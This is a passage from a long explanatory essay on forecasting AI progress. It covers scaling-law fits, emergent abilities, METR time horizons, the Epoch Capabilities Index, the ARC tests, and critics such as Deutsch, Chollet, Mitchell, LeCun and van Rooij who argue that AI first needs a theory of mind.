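| Extra loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
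| Total loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss a little, but its additional training text lowered it by more. With ten times the compute, split about equally between model size and training text, its loss would fall to about 1.92. Correcting the constants also reduces the estimate of how much improvement is left, because it puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.16 above the unavoidable loss, down from 0.23 with the original constants.

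Fitting such a formula is still risky. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for all the constants that fit a set of results almost equally well. On artificial data, they found two fits within 1 percent of the best that, when extended to 300 times the largest training run, gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75. On four real datasets, the estimates from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. If compute grows fivefold a year, those differences amount to between one and a half and three years of growth.

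Researchers have not settled on the formula either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one. It cut the error on distant extrapolations by more than four-fifths when fitted to part of one collection of training runs, but barely reduced it when fitted to the whole collection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different conditions can give different slopes.

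### From loss to abilities

Even so, a careful engineer can use these curves to make very good predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. Shortly after training began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is compute and the other letters are constants (*b* is negative). The prediction was very accurate. Outsiders could not repeat the exercise, because OpenAI kept the model's size and compute secret.

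OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecasts were good for most levels, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest level.

Predicting abilities is harder because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Very little text contains long multiplication, so learning to multiply lowers a model's loss by a tiny amount, and a forecaster who knows the loss to three decimal places still can't tell whether the model can multiply. Differences between models can also be small. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's typical probability for the right token was 13.9 percent and Gopher's was 13.5 percent.

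In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities cannot be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations got almost no three-digit additions right, but scores rose sharply above that level.

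Another example is Word in Context, a task in which a model judges whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw only one example first. Its developers thought the network's design might be the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM then succeeded with much the same design and about eight times the compute. GPT-3's developers had seen no improvement as their models grew and had no theory of when it would come, so they were too pessimistic about their own method.

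Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from one model to the next.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
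| 65% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The left column rises evenly, but the first model looks incapable on a test that accepts only perfect answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, much of the improvement no longer looked sudden.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that loss had been improving while the scores were still near zero. But they noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40 percent will choose it if the other three have 20 percent each, but not if one of them has 45. Predicting the score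 therefore requires predicting how the model will divide probability among the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. But a smoother measure, such as the share of digits a model gets right in a sum, helps forecasters only if they can convert it into the measure they care about, such as how often the whole sum is right, since a sum with one wrong digit is no use to an accountant.

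Whether a model learns a task can also depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), by Zhao and colleagues, compares models of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights. On many tasks, some of these models succeeded reliably and others failed completely. Larger models were more likely to succeed. In such cases, even with an accurate curve for average performance, a forecaster could at best estimate the probability that a single training run would succeed.

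In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often a simple curve can predict task scores from loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study, or 39 percent. On the others, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear pattern. Small changes in the set-up could also change the result. For example, a test of common sense gave a clean curve in one laboratory's experiments and an irregular one in another's, which had used fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues write that better methods may overcome these problems, and that a theory of scaling should explain exactly when scaling is unpredictable.

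Methods have improved since then. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that when engineers are choosing between training datasets, small experiments with smoother measures can make results on five popular benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable, using 0.01 percent of the final compute.

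The most promising recent method for predicting the performance of larger models is to give small models hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of a worked solution. Scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint, even for models that otherwise scored near zero. A bigger hint had much the same effect as more compute. So if a hint raises a small model's score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, the score with the hint suggests how a model with a hundred times the compute will do without one.

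Researchers fitted one S-shaped curve to hints and compute together, then set the hint to zero to predict how larger models would score. In their most detailed test, the hints came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced the smaller models' choice of words. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on a set of school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9 percent. The forecast based on hints was within 3 percentage points of that score, while the forecast from an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, using hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

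Researchers made these large improvements without a theory of why the curves exist. But each hint requires a worked solution or a stronger model, and neither exists for a problem that nobody has solved.

### The length of tasks

Forecasters who care about abilities can also skip loss and plot the abilities directly against the date. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI agents, does this with the length of tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon as follows:

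1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. It can be written as

   *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

   where *k* sets how steeply success falls off with length.
4. The time horizon is *h*, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

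If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. These task lengths are the time a person needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Growth had indeed sped up. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, released the next February. By Jack Clark's figures, the horizon has doubled about ten and a half times since 2022, or once every four and a half months. METR's estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain, because it has few tasks that take people that long.

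The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a very simple model might explain the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, 90 percent on tasks a seventh as long, and 99 percent on tasks a seventieth as long. For the agent to reach 99 percent on the tasks it now completes half the time, its horizon would have to double about six times, which would take a little over two years at four and a half months per doubling.

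Ord's model is the closest thing here to a causal model, since it derives the curve from the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Its errors can therefore show where that assumption is wrong. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.5 gave a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, whereas Ord's formula would put the second at about an hour and a half. Opus 4.5 evidently failed on many short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length. Ord also noticed that people do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because they catch their own mistakes.

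### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark lasts only a few years before the best models score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines about 50 of them into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))),

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

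Suppose *s* is 1, and an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 73 percent on the same benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one, and the latest model scores 50 percent on the hard one. The newer model is then one unit above the old one and one unit below the latest. The latest model is therefore two units above the old one, although the two have no benchmark in common.

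Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis had found that progress nearly doubled in speed in about April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195*. GPT-5 had scored 150 fifteen months before Fable 5.2's record, and a rise of 14 points a year from that score would have reached only about 168.

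### What the axes measure

Much of the apparent difference in the pace of progress between the two graphs comes from the choice of scale. Time horizons grow exponentially, while the index rises in a nearly straight line, but the index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon.

Neither scale measures a known quantity of intelligence. If minutes were units of ability, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Perhaps the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in the horizon may reflect steady growth in ability.

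The gaps between models on the index depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and give different gaps. Epoch also chooses the numbers on the scale. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index first appeared and 150 after Epoch changed the units.

The choice of benchmarks could also explain part of the faster rise in the index. Many of those that researchers have added since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which laboratories have worked hardest to improve. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since METR's horizon began growing faster at about the same time on its own set of tasks.

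Early thermometers had a similar weakness. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, and nobody could tell which had degrees of equal size. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on the liquid. AI researchers have no theory from which to define such a scale for intelligence, so they can say with some confidence which of two models is more capable, but not by how much.

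A forecaster does not need equal units to predict when the line will reach a concrete threshold, such as a horizon of one month. It is still difficult to know what a model can do at that threshold, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, which many jobs lack. Fast growth reduces the effect of choosing the wrong threshold, as it does with estimates of the brain's computing power, and a tenfold error moves the date by only about 15 months. But no horizon will be long enough if a job requires an ability that METR's tasks do not test.

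### When trends end

Rodney Brooks, the designer of the layered robots, made a broader case against relying on these trend lines in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), which retold the history of steam. Steam engines drained mines, then drove factories, ships and trains, and steam turbines made large-scale electricity possible. Around 1900 steam stopped spreading to new uses. Steam cars lost to petrol cars, and steam was never suitable for aeroplanes.

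Brooks drew the same lesson for neural networks and reinforcement learning. They have had one success after another, but newer technologies eventually replaced all earlier ones, and these methods may also "run out of steam". Brooks asked when this might happen and how far the methods can go first, and answered both questions "We do not know." Brooks concluded that people should already be working on successors, because new technologies take decades to become practical. Steam engines had been in use for 57 years before anyone thought of the separate condenser that made them efficient.

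Brooks is right that a trend line doesn't show when it will end. But people kept finding new uses for steam over almost two centuries, and steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity. The argument that every technology is eventually replaced is consistent with neural networks stalling next year or in 2150. Like Sutton's claim that general methods win "ultimately", it gives no date.

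The record since 2017 gives some reason to expect the trends to last a while longer. Loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. Where the two measures of ability left their earlier trends, in 2024, they went up. Someone who had extended METR's seven-month doubling time for two years from then would have expected horizons to grow about elevenfold. At the faster rate, they grew about fortyfold. (Most people's own forecasts were too low as well.)

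One likely cause of the faster growth is that laboratories began training models to reason at length before answering. The formula *L*(*N*, *D*) has no term for such reasoning, so nobody could have derived the change from it. Brooks can fairly cite this as a case of a curve changing without warning. It also shows that a trend in abilities can outlast the technique that started it, as Moore's law outlasted several ways of making chips. The trend will continue only if researchers keep finding new techniques, as Brooks wants them to.

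Someone with no theory can still put rough odds on how long a trend will last. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed assuming that we are looking at a random moment in its life. If it has already lasted *T* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

METR's trend is about seven years old. A rule that estimates how long a trend will last from its age gives it a 78 percent chance of lasting another two years and an even chance of lasting another seven. If the trend began with the ImageNet result of 2012, the chance of another two years is 88 percent. The rule is crude, and a forecaster has to decide when the trend started, but it provides a range of probabilities where there would otherwise be no estimate.

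With a theory, forecasters could work out when to stop trusting a trend line, as astronomers can use celestial mechanics to work out when a cycle of eclipses will stop holding. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with simple empirical laws in physics, such as Boyle's law that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure. The later theory of molecules explained why that law fails for dense gases, whose molecules take up much of the space and attract one another. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning whose limits are equally explicit.

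Some limits can be predicted without a theory. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a model never runs out of new text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, over 200 times what Chinchilla was trained on. Since the best amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, a laboratory following their advice would use it all at about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year from 2022, that would happen around 2028. Nobody can calculate how well models will learn from text they generate themselves, or from practice on tasks that a computer can check, so nobody can calculate whether running out of human writing will slow progress at all.

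## 2012–2026: arguments that AI needs a theory of mind first

Some critics of AI think more data and computing power will not produce human-level AI until researchers understand something about minds that they don't understand yet. A theory of mind here means an account of how minds work, not the psychologists' sense of people's ability to work out what others are thinking. Dreyfus said much the same of symbolic AI in the 1960s. The recent critics disagree about what is missing, but most of their arguments imply testable limits on what today's methods can do.

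### Deutsch and new explanations

David Deutsch's 2012 argument draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can derive a theory from observations, because any set of observations fits many theories. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, quotes one of Deutsch's examples. He had seen calendars with years beginning with 19 thousands of times, but he was not surprised when years began with 20 instead, because he knew how calendars work.

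Deutsch also argued that programmers can't get new explanations out of a machine by specifying what they want. If they wanted a program to explain dark matter and gave it a list of acceptable answers, none of those answers would be new, because the programmers would have had to think of them first. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concluded that the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped" by anyone who wants to create AGI. If he is right, laboratories that keep using this technique should not be expected to build machines that create new knowledge.

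They kept using it, and in 2026 their models made mathematical discoveries. One was a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim that among *n* points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Mathematicians had been stuck on it since the 1930s. The AI took 88 hours, according to Mukunda (2026) in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*.

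Deutsch's reasoning about dark matter doesn't work for such problems. A mathematician can state exactly what would count as a proof without knowing one, and a computer can check each step. This gives programmers a testable objective that doesn't contain the answer. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued similarly that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and test them against existing data. The same commenter thought creativity was just search, made efficient by experience with similar problems. Another replied that one could equally define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. The complaint was fair, because the definition leaves out how to guide the search. Training has since supplied much of that guidance, at least in mathematics, though nobody can fully explain how it works.

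Deutsch's better defence is that solving a problem is only part of thinking. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he holds that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

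The discoveries of 2026 don't meet that standard. People had posed both problems long before and had decided what a solution would look like. Mathematics is also a favourable subject for AI. Mukunda observes that AI has changed fields with plenty of training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, whereas particle physicists lack the data to choose between the theories they already have. Proving a result is also different from inventing a theory. According to *Interview with Micah Zarin*, which predates the autumn's results, language models had not yet shown much ability to invent new theories of mathematics, and it would be premature to conclude that they soon will or that they won't.

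Deutsch's claim is wrong about mathematical proofs and still open for much else. It was also a poor guide to forecasting. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the point that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Anyone who accepted this had no reason to revise a forecast of AGI, however much AI programs improved.

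### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet gave his own account in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that intelligence is not skill but efficiency at acquiring new skills. A chess program may play well because its makers gave it a lot of knowledge or let it practise on millions of games, and neither would help it learn a different game quickly. In simplified form, a system's score for learning one task is

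*GD* / (*P* + *E*).

- *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task differs from what the system has met before.
- *P* is the relevant knowledge the system started with.
- *E* is the experience it needed to learn the task.

Suppose two systems each start with 100 units of relevant knowledge and master the same game. If one needed 100 units of experience and the other needed 900, the first scores five times as high. A system's intelligence is its average score over many tasks.

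Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, just as nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. His practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting, and Chollet made each one new so that practice would help little.

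If Chollet was right, making language models larger without changing how they work should do little for their ARC scores, and at first this was correct. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored about 10 percent on a test where people consistently score above 95. But an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, had already scored 76 percent. Chollet and his colleagues then made two harder tests.

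| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles | December 2024 | o3, early version | 76% |
| | February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder puzzles | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
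| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The ARC-AGI-3 figures in the table are for the standard set-up. The spring score comes from *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and Mowshowitz reported the two GPT-6.2 Astra scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

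ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a simple game without explaining the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works, and plan (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). People can solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes, so a program that tries everything will do badly.

Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. A person in the same position would forget all their thoughts after each move except those they had written down. With a set-up that keeps the reasoning and summarises older material, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100. The standard set-up makes it easier to compare companies' models, but the adapted one is closer to how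 people would use them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's play with that of about 500 members of the public. In the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the test's makers had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it solved a game. They had chosen this difference to distinguish AI from people because it followed from Chollet's theory, but the difference held for less than six months.

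In early 2026, Chollet expected laboratories to need about a year to master ARC-AGI-3. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he now thinks progress is twice as fast as he had predicted and expects AGI sooner than he did before.

Still, Astra may not be intelligent in Chollet's sense. The test counts only the actions a model takes in the game, whereas *E* in his formula includes all its relevant earlier practice. In an interview quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet described the laboratories' work on ARC-AGI-2 as "preemptive brute forcing", meaning that they tried to guess every possible puzzle in advance and train on it. He expected them to do the same for ARC-AGI-3. If Astra practised on thousands of similar games, it learned much less efficiently than its score suggests. Outsiders can't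 check whether it did, because OpenAI has not published its training data.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not call Astra AGI, on the grounds that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not be proof. That is consistent, since a test can be necessary without being sufficient, but it is awkward for forecasters, who could take a low score as evidence that AGI was far off and then give little weight to a high one. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited GPT models' almost flat scores on ARC-AGI-2, which have since risen nearly to the maximum, as evidence against rapid progress, and added that even 100 percent would not show that a system was AGI.

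Another group of critics took some encouragement from Astra's notes, in which it tracked each game using a compact code for objects, rules and planned moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this vindication after nearly a decade of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world, though he added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He has a point about the symbols, but OpenAI's engineers apparently did not have to design the notation. This looks like another case of training producing something that theorists had expected people to build in.

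### Mitchell and misleading assumptions

In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked reasoning models to state the rules they used on puzzles like Chollet's. The best models gave about as many correct answers as people, but their rules relied more often than people's on superficial features of the grids instead of the idea the puzzle was meant to test. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people misjudge AI because they draw the same conclusions from its successes as they would from a person's.

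In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell listed assumptions that lead people to expect too much. One is Dreyfus's continuum, the idea that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Another is that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. Her June 2026 essay, The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, adds that a person's skill at one thing usually predicts their skill at similar things, but an AI system's often doesn't. Researchers at Apple gave models this sort of school problem:

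Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have?

The answer is 190. The remark about size is irrelevant, but a model that treats it as an instruction to subtract will answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems that contained such a remark.

Benchmarks can hide these weaknesses. The questions may have been in a model's training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A model may also get the right answer for the wrong reason. One network learned to identify malignant skin lesions partly by detecting a ruler in the photograph, because doctors had more often included one when the lesion was malignant.

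Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists have long studied minds they can't simply question. Early in the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse questions whose answers they didn't know, and it failed. It had been using small changes in the questioner's posture to tell when to stop tapping.

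Mitchell infers that forecasts based on benchmarks will be too optimistic. Her best example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Yale Review essay points out that, ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. A radiologist's job includes much more than classifying images, but people mostly test AI on separate tasks with clear answers. Mitchell quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think this is why AI researchers consistently overestimate the technology's practical effects.

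She also thinks the name "artificial intelligence" encourages people to imagine a mind. Newell and Simon had preferred "complex information processing". Some scholars instead compare language models to the printing press or the library, as technologies for using what other people have learned. Neither comparison is evidence about how fast change will come, but the choice between them affects forecasts. Someone who pictures a library will expect changes to spread over decades, while someone who pictures a new kind of worker may expect them in a few years.

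Her argument is strongest for forecasts about jobs. It is weaker for forecasts about what AI can do, because much better models have since replaced those used in the kiwi experiments. If skills don't go together in AI as they do in people, forecasts based on human intuition will be unreliable, but they could be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. For example, a forecaster who assumed that AI must become reliable at simple things before it could do very hard ones would not have expected a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

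### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who had defended deep learning against the charge of alchemy, makes a narrower objection. He thinks neural networks can reach human-level AI, but not by learning to predict text. In his view, an intelligent machine needs to predict the results of possible actions using a world model, and to plan by comparing those predictions.

LeCun's main premise is that people rarely write down what everyone knows about the physical world. In January 2022 he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly answer what happens to the object. In August 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate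 human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet network and later co-founded OpenAI, held the opposite view. According to The Yale Review essay, he argued in 2023 that a network has to learn about the world to predict text accurately. To guess the last word of "the glass fell off the table and", it helps to represent something about glass and gravity. But in 2025 he said that these models generalise dramatically worse than people, so he accepts that something important is missing.

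LeCun had a second argument, about mistakes. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 tries. Language models now complete tasks that take a skilled person hours and require far more than 10,000 tokens. They could almost never do this if this description were accurate, so either fatal mistakes are very rare or the models often correct them. Ord's model of agents rests on the same assumption.

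GPT-6 Astra is also a problem for the claim about planning. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, ARC Prize gave it tools for running its own code. Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to model fights and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these programs amount to a small world model and planner. However, the maze is very small and the effects of each action are certain, while LeCun's examples come from kitchens and roads, which are larger and less predictable.

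LeCun's claim about language alone may never be cleanly tested, because the laboratories also train their models on images and on tasks with checkable results. If one of these models reached human-level AI, he could correctly say that it had not learned from language alone. His claim would still stand, but it would be of little use to a forecaster.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. In December 2026 they are still the central component of the leading products, but the deadline is more than three years away.

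LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build the alternative. In his preferred design, a network is given part of a video and predicts an abstract summary of the rest instead of every pixel. The summary can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's former group at Meta trained such a network on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could control a robot arm to pick up objects and put them down in laboratories that were not in its training data. In January 2026 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence. The robot results are promising, but nothing yet shows that his approach would reach superintelligence sooner.

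### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in 2024, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They offered a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like cognition by machine learning in a practical amount of time. It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect learning methods and can collect as much data on human behaviour as she likes. Her task is as follows:

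- She receives examples of situations, and of what a person might do in each, from some distribution *D*.
- She must find a program no longer than a given limit, *K*.
- In a new situation from *D*, the program must choose behaviour that suits the situation noticeably more often than it would by chance.

This is a very modest goal, since a program could meet it and still be wrong most of the time. The theorem is that no tractable method can achieve it. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, but one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10³⁰. The proof is by contradiction:

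1. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is extremely hard to tell two kinds of data apart. In one, some short program predicts every answer. In the other, no short program does better than chance.
2. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a tractable method. She can run it on data of unknown kind and test the resulting program on new examples.
3. If the program does better than chance, the data are of the first kind. If it doesn't, they are of the second kind.
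4. Her method would then give a fast solution to Hirahara's problem, and through it to thousands of others for which almost every expert believes no fast method exists. She therefore doesn't have one.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that the AI systems companies build will remain poor imitations of human thought. They also concluded that researchers should use AI to develop theories of the mind instead of treating AI as a replacement for those theories.

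Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto objected that the second step requires more than the proof establishes. Hirahara's result covers data with any pattern, including patterns that would never occur in practice, whereas Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour. People's actions are highly structured because people share bodies, languages and goals. A method that exploits this structure could work quickly on human data and still fail on the arbitrary data that Hirahara's result covers. Guerzhoy argued that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of the patterns that a particular learning system can learn easily.

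The objection is convincing. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about people, so one could use the same method to prove that no machine can learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. People had earlier made the same mistake with the bound on training examples and the no-free-lunch theorem, taking a worst-case result to describe the ordinary case. Even a correct theorem of this form would be of little help to a forecaster, because it concerns how running time grows and doesn't identify a size at which learning becomes impractical.

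Many researchers nevertheless shared the general doubt. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. About 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. A respondent could give that answer and still expect AGI within five years, if they thought someone would find the missing methods by then, so the result doesn't show that most respondents thought AGI was far away. Approaches have also changed since early 2025, so AGI might arrive soon without proving the majority wrong.

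### Using AI to find the theory

People who think AI needs a theory first have usually assumed that people will find it, but Marcel Binz and colleagues have tried to use AI to help find one. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language and trained Meta's language model Llama to predict what the participants did next, creating a model they called Centaur.

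Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out. Across the experiments, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for the original Llama and 57 percent for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one task's story with flying carpets, added a third option to a task that had offered two, or gave it a test of logical reasoning unlike anything in its training.

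Centaur resembles the single program Newell wanted, which would perform all of psychology's small tasks. Newell also wanted that program to explain the results, though, and nobody can yet find an explanation in Centaur's billions of weights. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues called Centaur a model without a theory. They found that it could repeat 256 digits from memory, whereas a typical person can repeat about seven. A theory of human memory should explain that limit, which Centaur doesn't reproduce.

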